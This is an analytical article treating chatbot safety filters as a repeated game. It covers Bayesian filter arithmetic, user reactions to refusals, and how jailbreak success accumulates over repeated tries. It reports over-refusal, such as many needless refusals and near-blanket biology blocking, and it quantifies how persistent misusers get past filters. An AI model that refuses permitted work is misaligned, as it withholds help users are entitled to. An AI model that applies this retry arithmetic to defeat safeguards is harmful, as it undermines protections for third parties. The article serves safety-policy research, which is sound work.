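# Chatbot safety policy as a repeated game with users who probe its limits

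## The provider, the users and the basic game

A company that runs a chatbot (the provider) has to decide which requests the chatbot will answer. Most raise no difficulty, but a small share touch on subjects where an answer could help someone do serious harm, such as dangerous pathogens or flaws in computer systems. For these, the provider needs a safety policy, which is a rule for when to answer, when to answer in part and when to refuse. Users who are refused often reword the request, explain why they want to know, split it into smaller questions or open another account, though some give up. The provider sees some of this and adjusts the policy.

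Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide, gives a way to reason about this exchange. A legitimate user sends a request that would do no serious harm if answered, however alarming it sounds. A misuser would use the answer to cause serious harm. Game theorists call this difference the user's type, and the provider cannot see it. For example, a nurse and a poisoner may well ask about lethal doses in the same words. Both types of user probe the policy by sending varied requests and learning from the replies where its limit lies.

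### How a chatbot refuses

Refusals come from several places, including the model itself, which the provider trains to decline some requests. Early training taught the model to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable and to refuse the unacceptable ones entirely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, moved to training that scores the model's answers instead of relying on guesses about the user's intent. This training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards any kind of help, so the model learns to give partial answers that omit the details someone would need to act on them.

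A filter is a separate classifier that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. A flag is its judgement that something is suspect. Reading everything with a large classifier takes a lot of compute, so providers work in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A classifier that needs little compute reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. Because the first classifier doesn't block anything itself, it can be wrong often, and in one version it passed on about a tenth of all traffic. The finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run, against 0.38% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a similar filter,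 in which a fast classifier identifies the topic and a model trained to reason about the policy then decides whether to block.

Providers also set rules for accounts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses more kinds of cybersecurity requests. In more serious cases, a provider can suspend or ban the account.

A refusal or a triggered filter doesn't usually end the exchange. When a filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fires, a weaker model answers instead by default, and the user sees a notice saying so. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users who want to return to the stronger model that editing the earlier message before retrying often helps. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer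 a nearly identical one in another. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used this randomness to measure how refusals affect users, by comparing those who happened to be refused with those who happened to get an answer. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six there was no clear effect. The two public logs behind these figures lean towards enthusiasts and testers, so the sizes may not carry over to ordinary products, but users clearly often continue after a refusal.

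### One round

Strip the exchange down to a single round. A user, whose type the provider cannot see, sends a request. The provider answers, answers in part or refuses. Then both sides collect their payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad the result is for them. Leave partial answers aside for a moment, and suppose the payoffs are these:

| | Provider answers | Provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
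| Legitimate user | Provider +1, user gains | Both 0 |
| Misuser | Provider −200, user gains | Both 0 |

The provider's payoff here includes harm to third parties because we assume the provider cares about that harm or will have to pay for it. All the numbers in the example, including the 200, are illustrative, and those for real services will differ.

The provider's choice depends on its belief, meaning the probability *p* it assigns to the user being a misuser. If it answers, it gains 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 200 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is (1 − *p*) − 200*p*. If it refuses, it gets 0. The action with the highest expected payoff, given a player's belief and what the others are doing, is called a best response. Here the best response is to answer when *p* is below 1/201, or about 0.5%, and to refuse when *p* is above that. The provider can therefore be more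 than 99% sure that a user is harmless and still be right to refuse.

The request itself is often a poor basis for this belief. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. It adds that sophisticated actors know how to exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

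### Ten thousand borderline requests

Suppose the provider receives 10,000 borderline requests, 100 from misusers and 9,900 from legitimate users. With no further information, it believes each request has a 1% chance of coming from a misuser. That is twice the threshold, so its best response is to refuse them all. If it answered them all, it would gain 9,900 from legitimate users and lose 20,000 from misusers, for a net loss of 10,100.

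A filter changes this. Suppose it flags 95% of the misusers' requests and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate users | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Chance of misuse | 16.1% | 0.053% | 1% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. To get the chance of misuse after a flag, divide the probability that a request is both misuse and flagged by the probability that it is flagged at all:

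(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 16%.

For an unflagged request, the same rule gives 0.0005 / 0.941, or about 0.05%. This is well below the 0.5% threshold, while the figure for a flagged request is far above it, so the best response is to refuse flagged requests and answer the rest. This policy earns 9,405 from legitimate users and loses 1,000 to the five misusers who get through, for a net of 8,405.

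Of the 590 people refused, 495 are legitimate, so about 84% of refusals are false, even though the filter classifies 95% of each type correctly. The share is this high because misusers are rare, and it would be the same however well-meaning the provider was. The policy still makes sense, because answering those 590 requests would gain 495 and lose 19,000.

The best policy stays the same across a wide range of values around the assumed ratio of 200 between the harm of a misuse and the value of a legitimate answer. Refusing flagged requests is right as long as the ratio is above about 5.2 (495/95), and answering the others is right as long as it is below 1,881 (9,405/5). Above 1,881, the provider should refuse every borderline request, flagged or not. Anthropic's first policy for biology on Fable 5 looks like a judgement of roughly this kind. By its own account, the company launched the model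 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the filter to identify benign requests more precisely, and in its tests biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

The error rates are more doubtful than the figure of 200. A filter's false-alarm rate depends on who is asking. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic design, wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. If all 9,900 legitimate users were chemists asking the harder kind of question, about 2,579 of them would be refused and the provider's total would drop to roughly 6,300.

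Detection can fall short too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI reports that they refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Put those rates into the example and the provider earns about 6,015 with the newer safeguards and 3,041 with the older ones. It turns away more than four times as many legitimate users and still comes out ahead, because it stops 17 more misusers. (SecureBio's test requests are not a sample of real traffic, so this is arithmetic and not a forecast. At a cost of less than about 22 per misuse the older safeguards would win.)

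The word "borderline" also matters. If 590 flags made up 0.05% of a provider's traffic, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, the provider would receive 1.18 million requests in total. A hundred misusers among that many requests is under 0.01%, and a provider that knew only this average would be right to answer everybody. Applying a single belief to all requests gives a bad policy at either scale. A filter is useful because it splits the traffic into groups that call for different actions.

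Flagged requests come from about 5.2 legitimate users for each misuser, so a partial answer is better than a refusal if the harm it does in a misuser's hands is less than 5.2 times the good it does a legitimate user. If a partial answer is worth half as much as a full one to a legitimate user, the harm must stay below 2.6 times the value of a full answer to that user, which is 1.3% of the harm from a full answer. This strict limit explains the emphasis on leaving out anything actionable. Passing the request to a weaker model works on the same principle, because a student gets most of what they wanted, while a misuser gets only what the weaker model could have told them anyway.

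### Equilibrium and commitment

Users also choose whether to send a request, and their choice depends on the policy they expect. In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the provider's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule. The filter policy above is part of an equilibrium if sending a request takes almost no effort. Both types of user then send their requests, since each has some chance of an answer, and the provider refuses the flagged ones.

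Without a filter, the provider refuses everyone, and if sending a request takes any effort, nobody sends one. The 9,900 legitimate users get no help because the provider cannot tell them apart from the other 100.

Suppose next that a misuser has to do some work before sending a request, and that the effort is equivalent to a tenth of the answer's value to them. They succeed only 5% of the time against a provider who refuses every flagged request, so they stay away. The provider then earns 9,405. But now every flagged request comes from a legitimate user, and a provider deciding case by case would want to answer them. Misusers who foresaw this would come back. Refusing every flagged request therefore deters misusers only if the provider is sure to keep doing it after it stops looking necessary. Without that assurance, the parties end up playing mixed strategies, in which they choose actions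 at random with set probabilities.

A party commits when it fixes a policy before others act, so that they respond to it. The party that commits is called a Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, and the one that responds is the follower. The game is solved by working out how the follower would respond to each possible policy, then choosing the policy whose response suits the leader best. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) uses this method to study how AI services are priced. The provider sets a price and a default, and the user keeps the default, customises it or leaves. The provider in that model can also offer no service, which gives both sides a payoff of zero, as refusing everyone does here.

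Software makes commitment fairly easy, because a filter with a fixed threshold does not make exceptions for users who seem nice. But the commitment lasts only until the next update, which can come quickly. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning an input that gets the model to give an answer its policy forbids. Within weeks, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The looser biology filter followed in early August. A provider is therefore better described as committing temporarily, and users who expect the policy to change may find it worth waiting or testing again.

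### When the round repeats

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) models attacks on chatbot applications as sessions, where a session is a sequence of requests by one user, each of which can draw on the replies to earlier ones. Attackers and legitimate users have separate sessions. OpenAI expects "persistent probing" to be the main route to biological harm at its "High" risk level. It says it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer of safeguards, because a misuser would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. On that view, the loss of 200 results from a series of answers, and a provider that spots the pattern halfway through can still prevent much of the harm.

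To spot the pattern, the provider has to remember earlier rounds. Each round's revised belief becomes the starting belief for the next, so a user with one flag begins the following round at 16%. By Bayes' rule, a second flag would raise the belief to about 78% if it were independent of the first, but flags on one account are seldom independent. A toxicologist who sets off the filter once will probably set it off again for the same innocent reason, and a provider that ignores this will become confident that innocent users are harmful.

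In a repeated game, players also have future payoffs to consider. Game theorists weight these with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each round a player has to wait for it. The factor can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, or 10 when δ = 0.9.

This raises the provider's expected losses from both refusing and answering. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) models a provider and a subscriber who may drop a task when the answers keep failing and cancel the subscription if that happens often enough. Suppose one false refusal in ten drives a legitimate user away for good. At δ = 0.9 the later rounds are worth 9, so the average loss from a false refusal is 1.9 instead of 1. Suppose also that a misuser who gets an answer can get a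 similar one in every later round, bringing the total harm to 2,000. The threshold for answering then falls from a 0.5% chance of misuse to a little under 0.1%. Unflagged requests, at 0.05%, still qualify, but the margin shrinks from ninefold to less than twofold. With a longer future or a slightly worse filter, answering them would no longer be the right policy.

The threat of losing access can also deter users. Someone who values ordinary service at 1 a round would lose 9 by forfeiting all later rounds, so the threat should deter a breach worth less than 9 to them. It does little to deter someone who wants only one particular answer, or who can open a new account in a minute. According to the folk theorem, the best-known result about repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain many kinds of cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. The theorem assumes that players recognise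 each other from round to round, but a provider often can't recognise its users. OpenAI notes that a user can spread harmless-looking steps across sessions, accounts and products. It lets businesses that build on its models attach an identifier to each end user so that OpenAI can tell them apart.

Each side therefore has incomplete information. The provider sees the text, any attached files and the account's record, but not the user's purpose, and it seldom learns what the user did with the answer. It doesn't observe its own errors directly, because a misuser who gets through looks like a satisfied customer and a legitimate user who gives up looks like a deterred misuser. This is partly why Anthropic asks users to report wrongful blocks. The user sees the reply and perhaps a notice, but not the filter's score or threshold.

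The provider also chooses how much of its safeguards users can see. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against some kinds of help with AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made them visible after complaints. In an explanation reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that "visible safeguards can be probed" and so take longer to make robust. Anthropic also charges for certain refusals, including those from its biology filter, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

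When a legitimate user gets an answer, both the user and the provider gain, and a false refusal hurts both. A zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, therefore fits the provider's dealings with 100 users in the running example but not with the other 9,900. Some work on chatbot safety does start from a zero-sum game. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats each reply as a single zero-sum round in which the user's intent is uncertain and the model commits to the most helpful mix of candidate replies whose expected risk stays within a budget. This is a sensible way to guard against the worst case in one reply, but the paper doesn't cover longer conversations.

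Pfister and colleagues come closer with a score that adds security, such as the share of attackers who never succeed, to utility, such as the share of legitimate users who finish a session without a block. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much utility counts. For a single round, the payoffs in the running example amount to a weight of about one third on utility and two thirds on security. Nearly all the users that a provider with these payoffs refuses are legitimate. Legitimate users gain when the provider gets better at telling them from misusers, and some will go to trouble to help it do so, while misusers gain from keeping it confused.

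## What ordinary users do after a refusal

So far, the running example has used made-up numbers for misusers, legitimate users and their reactions to a refusal. Public chat logs and a few experiments give some idea of the real figures, although logs can't show what users intended.

### Who pushes against the limits

The largest study of this kind, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), pooled 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Nearly 90% of the conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, the same two logs of free public chatbots that Kireyev used. The rest include conversations that people chose to share online and records of two events at the DEF CON hacker conference where participants tested chatbots for weaknesses.

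To find jailbreak attempts, the researchers used software that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the chatbot's side scored at least 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's side did. This gave 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful attempts, together about 5% of all conversations.

They then asked whether the attempts were more complex than normal conversations, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. In a sample of about 104,000 conversations, 33 of the 36 differences were negligible and the other three were small. The largest was in length. A random user message from a successful attempt is longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. Conversations from specialist communities looked much like those of the general public.

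Users' behaviour also changed little over time. In WildChat, the only log with dates covering a long enough period, their messages stayed about as toxic and as complex from month to month. The chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates of the underlying models. They conclude that there is no endless arms race, because users don't seem to become more ingenious while the models improve.

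That conclusion depends heavily on the labels, which are deliberately assigned without regard to intent. Someone who swears at a chatbot or writes violent fiction can count as attempting a jailbreak, while someone who is planning a poisoning and asks politely counts as normal. A conversation can be labelled a "successful jailbreak" even if no safeguard was involved, as when a model readily helps a user write a crude joke. So the 5% doesn't estimate the share of users who are misusers, and the third of attempts labelled successful doesn't measure how often users get past safeguards. The labels also make a difference in complexity harder to find, because better-disguised harmful requests are more likely to be labelled normal.

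Another limitation is that the logs date mostly from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had weaker safeguards and people who could get what they wanted with little effort had no reason to try harder. Monthly averages can also stay flat while individual users learn, as long as newcomers keep arriving. Creo and colleagues did not follow anyone from a refusal to their next attempt, which is the step that matters in a repeated game. Their data support the narrower claim that most people who sent toxic messages to free chatbots in those years wrote much like everyone else. Expert testers put in far more work than these users did.

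### How people take a refusal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people with good and bad motives react differently. Each of 480 participants in the United States put eight prewritten questions to simulated chatbots, which gave 3,840 question-and-reply pairs to rate. Participants imagined an innocent motive for half the questions and a harmful one for the other half. One question, for example, was how to recover deleted messages from a phone, either to help a relative or to expose someone else's private conversations.

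The replies ranged from a full answer to a bare refusal. The partial answers were general and left out anything the user could act on, without mentioning that they did so. The study's regression gives these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
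| Refusal with reasons | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

A bare refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points, and a partial answer raised it by 1.11, less than half as much. The participant's motive explained almost none of the variation in these ratings.

Zheng and colleagues report one difference between the motives, that refusals bothered people with a harmful motive more, but their figures suggest the opposite. Their regression has separate terms for the motive, the reply, the combination of the two, and whether the chatbot treated the motive correctly. In this experiment the motive and the reply together determine whether the treatment was correct, so the terms mean little until they are added up. The totals imply that a bare refusal lowered willingness to keep using the chatbot by about 3.5 points for people with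 an innocent motive and 2.5 for people with a harmful one. Partial answers lowered it by 1.4 and 1.0 points, respectively.

If real users are like this, a false refusal puts off a legitimate user somewhat more than a correct refusal puts off a misuser. But the participants were only pretending to have these motives, and many of the questions were tame (one was about how vaccines work). They also saw only one reply to each question and couldn't argue with it.

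People judging replies to their own prompts dislike refusals too. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two chatbots and choose the better reply or declare a tie. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%. Refusals on ethical or safety grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other chatbot gave an ordinary reply.

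Many of these refusals were probably unnecessary. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks for content such as hate, violence and illegal activity, and 70% passed. The prompts that passed included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on these prompts and 11% on the ones the tool flagged, so users were a little more forgiving when the request was plainly sensitive. But a request that passes isn't necessarily legitimate, because a careful misuser's request would pass too.

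Chatbot Arena is unusual because the rival's answer is already on the screen. The 4% reflects what people prefer when switching takes no effort, and someone with a subscription and months of saved conversations will put up with more. Pasch also excluded conversations with more than one prompt, so the data contain no retries.

### The next message

Kireyev comes closest to measuring what people do next. He had an AI model sort the next message in each of the 3,046 conversations that continued after a refusal. Leaving aside blank messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request and 20% escalated, which includes threats and manipulation as well as jailbreak attempts. Setting these shares against all 22,242 refusals in the same data gives a rough rate for each response:

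| What the user did next in the same conversation | Per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 863 |
| Repeated or reworded the request | 69 |
| Escalated | 23 |
| Sent a blank message | 18 |
| Changed the subject | 12 |
| Complained | 10 |
| Something else | 5 |

Not all of the 863 left because of the refusal, since people often stop after one reply anyway. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that about 14% of refused conversations continued, and that about 28% would have continued if the model had answered. Some of those who stopped also came back. In that model's data, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses that appear more than once. In one case, the same question came from one address twice in a month. The conversation in which the model refused ended there, and the one in which it answered continued. Counting retries only within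 conversations therefore misses an unknown number of retries in new ones.

The rates also vary with the users. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance that a user continued the conversation by 7.6 percentage points in one sample of WildChat and by 2.9 points in another, though the model version was the same. In a sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals appeared to make users more likely to continue, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev attributes the apparent increase to persistent users who tried to get past the refusals.

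Retrying after a refusal may be only weak evidence of bad intent, because people routinely reword their requests to chatbots. In Kireyev's sample, 83% of follow-up messages after an answer also repeated or refined the previous request. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected users' reports of their own chatbot use, found follow-up prompts in 80% of coding and debugging conversations. Participants said that 30% of conversations with follow-ups had failed, compared with 12% of those with a single prompt. People often keep asking because they haven't yet got what they need, and neither has a legitimate user who has just met a false refusal.

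Bayes' rule shows how strongly a retry suggests misuse. In the running example, the filter flags 95 misusers and 495 legitimate users, so the chance of misuse after a flag is 16%. Suppose 80% of the flagged misusers and 40% of the flagged legitimate users try again. Then 76 misusers and 198 legitimate users retry, and the chance of misuse after a retry is 28%. Almost three quarters of the people who retry are still legitimate, even though misusers are twice as likely to retry.

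Misusers would account for most retries only if they were more than 5.2 times as likely to retry as legitimate users. That is possible. If every misuser retried and only a tenth of legitimate users did, about two thirds of retries would come from misusers. Nobody has published separate retry rates for the two groups, and providers can't calculate them from the logs, which don't record intent. But because rewording a request is ordinary behavior, a provider has little reason to assume such a large gap and should treat a retry by itself as weak evidence of bad intent.

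The provider can learn more from what the user changes. Escalation made up 20% of follow-ups after a refusal and 6.5% after an answer, so it is less typical of everyday use than rewording. Still, some of those who escalate will be annoyed legitimate users or people testing the chatbot for fun. Complaints rose proportionally more, from 1% of follow-ups after an answer to 8% after a refusal, and a complaint hardly suggests malicious intent.

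### Leaving for a rival

A refused user can also take the request somewhere else. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental-health conversations and interviewed 16 of them (six users and ten mental-health professionals). One user switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as they wanted but could at least give some guidance. Another had been angry at the time but came to accept the refusals: "I realize it did it for a reason". A third understood the chatbot's caution but still felt that nobody could help.

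First reactions to a refusal may overstate its lasting damage. Tang and colleagues showed the survey participants examples of refusals, and the participants rated the short-term effect at 3.5 on average and the long-term effect at 4.1, on a scale where 4 is neutral. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so typical refusals may be less harmful.

Six interviews are too few to estimate a rate of switching, and no published figure appears to exist for how many users leave a chatbot for good, or move to a rival, because of a refusal. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Li and colleagues, in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress. A model of refusals needs the share of refusals that lead to a departure, which can be very different from the share of departures that follow a failure.

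This missing number matters more for some requests than for others. At the earlier discount factor of 0.9, the provider loses 10 instead of 1 when a false refusal drives a legitimate user away. If all 495 false refusals in the example drove users away, the provider would lose 4,950. Refusing the 95 flagged misusers prevents a loss of 19,000, so the provider should refuse flagged requests even in this extreme case.

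For less dangerous subjects, the best policy can depend on how many users leave after a false refusal. If nobody leaves, refusing flagged requests is right when a misuse does more than 5.2 times as much harm as a legitimate answer does good. If every false refusal loses a user, the harm has to be more than 52 times as large. Much ordinary advice on medicines or computer security might fall between those two values.

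A rival chatbot can also reduce the harm that a refusal prevents. In the basic game, a refused misuser gets nothing, but a misuser who gets the same answer from another chatbot does the same harm. If the provider cares about all harm, including harm from a rival's answers, refusing flagged requests in the example would still be right unless more than about 97% of the refused misusers got what they wanted elsewhere. With a harm ratio of 20 instead of 200, the limit would be about 74%. A provider that worries only about harm it could be blamed for has no reason to account for misusers who succeed elsewhere.

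A rival chatbot makes a false refusal less harmful to legitimate users, because they can still get help there. More of the harm falls on the provider, which loses the customer. Competition can therefore push a provider to be more lenient even when its refusals do users little lasting harm.

Departures also change the mix of users. Suppose the filter keeps flagging the same people, a tenth of the remaining legitimate users leave after each refusal, and the misusers stay. After ten rounds, 173 of the 495 legitimate users remain, and the chance that a flagged user is a misuser has risen from 16% to about 35%. Economists call this adverse selection. The policy drives away the users the provider would most like to keep, which makes strictness look more justified. If the misusers leave first, perhaps because they want only one answer and don't care who gives it, the chance of misuse falls instead.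 A provider can use its account records to count the refused users who stop coming back, but it can't tell from them which users were legitimate or whether a rival answered them.

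## Repeated attempts against a fixed policy

So far, each user in the running example has sent one borderline request and accepted the result. This is close to true for most people. In Kireyev's logs, only about 9% of refusals led to a reworded or escalated request in the same conversation. But a misuser who badly wants a particular answer has good reason to keep trying. As long as the provider leaves its policy unchanged, each new request is another chance to get past the filter.

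### The arithmetic of retrying

From here on, *p* stands for the chance that a single try gets an answer, and no longer for the provider's belief. Suppose that tries are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Then *n* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The filter in the example misses 5% of misusers' requests, so a misuser with 20 free tries has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The table below assumes that refused users of both types keep trying until they succeed or run out of tries, and that each misuser who succeeds causes the provider a one-time loss of 200.

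| Tries allowed | Misusers who get an answer | Legitimate users who get an answer | Provider's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 8,405 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 99.75% | 7,925 |
| 5 | 22.6% | over 99.9% | 5,376 |
| 13 | 48.7% | over 99.9% | 167 |
| 14 | 51.2% | over 99.9% | −347 |
| 20 | 64.2% | over 99.9% | −2,930 |

The provider does better with this policy than it would by refusing every borderline request if users make up to 13 tries, and worse if they make 14 or more. But its payoff starts falling with the second try, which raises it by 470 by helping 470 more legitimate users and reduces it by 950 by letting through about five more misusers. Later tries let through more misusers and help almost no additional legitimate users.

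The total reaches zero when about half the misusers have succeeded, which takes roughly 0.68/*p* tries, where *p* is the filter's miss rate. Halving the miss rate therefore doubles the number of tries before the total reaches zero. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards let through 17.1% of the requests they should have refused. At the rates it measured, the total turns negative between the third and fourth try.

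More recent measurements of *p* come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public competitions to break them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed would be between 25% and 72%, depending on the model and subject. The attempts were purpose-built attacks, so these rates are more informative about skilled misusers than about people who simply ask again.

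How often misusers retry matters as much as how well the filter works. If they tried again after only 9% of refusals, as ordinary users do, about 5.5% of them would eventually get an answer, hardly more than the 5% who succeed the first time. For the provider's total to reach zero, they would have to retry after about 95% of refusals. The danger from retries therefore comes almost entirely from a small group of very persistent people, and averages over all users contain little information about them.

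### When to give up

Each try takes the user some time or effort, if only a minute of typing. Let *c* be the value the user places on that time or effort, *V* the value of the answer, and *p* the chance that a try gets it. Another try is worth making as long as *pV* is greater than *c*.

If the user knows the chance *p* that a try succeeds, and *p* never changes, a failure gives them no reason to stop. Anyone who found the first try worthwhile should carry on until they succeed. On average this takes 1/*p* tries and a total effort of *c*/*p*, where *c* is the effort of one try. A misuser with a 5% chance per try needs 20 tries on average and should start only if the answer is worth more than 20 times the effort of one try.

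This undermines the earlier example of deterrence, in which a misuser had to do preparatory work equivalent to a tenth of the answer's value. A single try with a 5% chance of success wasn't worth that work. But if the misuser does the work once and can then retry with no further effort, two tries give a 9.75% chance, just below the 10% needed, and three give 14.3%. A misuser who expects three such tries will therefore do the work.

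Real users don't know *p* and have to estimate it. A convenient way to describe their uncertainty is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, that act like counts of past successes and failures. The user's estimate of *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after *n* failures in a row it drops to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Suppose the answer is worth 40 tries, so that the user stops once the estimate reaches 2.5%. Here are three users who all start with an estimate of 5%:

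| How sure the user is at the start | Estimate after 20 failures | Gives up after |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 1.9) | 0.5% | 2 failures |
| Somewhat (*a* = 1, *b* = 19) | 2.5% | 20 failures |
| Very (*a* = 10, *b* = 190) | 4.5% | 200 failures |

(The user only has to look one try ahead, because the estimate can't rise again without a success, and a success ends the search.)

Both users start with the same estimate, but the one who is very sure of it makes a hundred times as many attempts as the one who is hardly sure. That confidence might come from having got past similar refusals before or from reading that others have. A policy can therefore discourage newcomers but fail to stop experienced users.

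Legitimate users will often be among the first to give up. A student who values an answer at ten times the effort of rewording the question should retry only if they think the chance of success is above 10%. After two or three refusals on the same topic, they may reasonably conclude that the chatbot won't discuss it. A misuser who values the answer at a hundred times the effort of a try will continue until their estimate falls to 1%. Making each try require more effort discourages people who care only a little about the answer, whatever their motive, and many of them are legitimate users.

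### When tries are not independent

Except for the falling estimate, all of this arithmetic assumes that each try is independent and has the same odds. In practice, a filter often flags a request because of its subject, which rewording doesn't change. In the extreme case, a user gets the same verdict however often they ask, so 5% of the misusers succeed on their first try and the rest never do. The provider's total stays at 8,405 whether it allows one try or a thousand, and the 495 legitimate users who met a false refusal are refused every time. Between these extremes, retrying helps both groups less as the verdicts on a user's tries become more correlated.

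Tries can also depend on each other. If a misuser learns more about where the limit lies from each refusal, the tenth try is more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula underestimates the risk.

In Gray Swan's competition, 4,508 testers sent 5.7 million messages, an average of over 1,200 each, and broke a model 157,308 times. The average success rate of 2.8% per message is misleading. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, practically everyone who sent 1,200 messages would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 testers did. The totals don't show how many messages each person sent, and some of the others probably sent just a few, but even 25 independent tries would have given each of them an even chance of succeeding. Many testers probably had a much lower chance than 2.8% per message, while the 1,179 who succeeded, with 133 breaks each on average, probably had a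 higher one.

### Why success grows slowly

Requests differ in the same way as testers. Suppose each forbidden request has its own value of *p*, which stays the same from try to try. The easy requests succeed early, leaving mostly hard ones, so the average chance of success on the next try keeps falling among those that remain. This decline follows the same mathematics as the falling estimate of the user who was unsure about *p*.

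If *p* varies across requests according to the Beta distribution with *a* = 1 and *b* = 19, the share of requests that survive *n* tries is 19/(19 + *n*). For large *n*, this share follows a power law, meaning it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* raised to a fixed exponent. The exponent equals *a*, which is 1 here, so doubling the number of tries roughly halves the share. If *p* were the same for all requests, the share would instead shrink exponentially, by the same fraction on every try.

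The next table compares three sets of requests, all with an average chance of 5% on the first try.

| Tries | No differences between requests | Moderate differences (*a* = 1, *b* = 19) | Large differences (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 51% | 23% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 84% | 34% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 98% | 48% |

In the running example, if misusers' requests differ moderately and every legitimate user eventually gets through, the provider's total turns negative between the 18th and 19th tries instead of between the 13th and 14th. If the requests differ greatly, it turns negative after about 1,370 tries. The provider therefore can't predict how well a filter will withstand repeated attempts just from knowing that it misses 5% of them. The provider also needs to know whether the filter misses every kind of request occasionally or a few kinds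 nearly always.

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how the chance of a successful jailbreak grows with repeated attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, write the chance of success within *k* samples as 1 − E[*P*ᵏ], where *P* is the chance that one reply to a given request is safe and E is the average over requests. At large *k*, the result depends on the safest requests. If some have practically no chance of failing, growth follows a power law. If even the safest has some minimum chance of failing, an exponential term eventually takes over. With a minimum of 1% per try, for example, fewer than one request in 20,000 would get only safe replies in a thousand tries.

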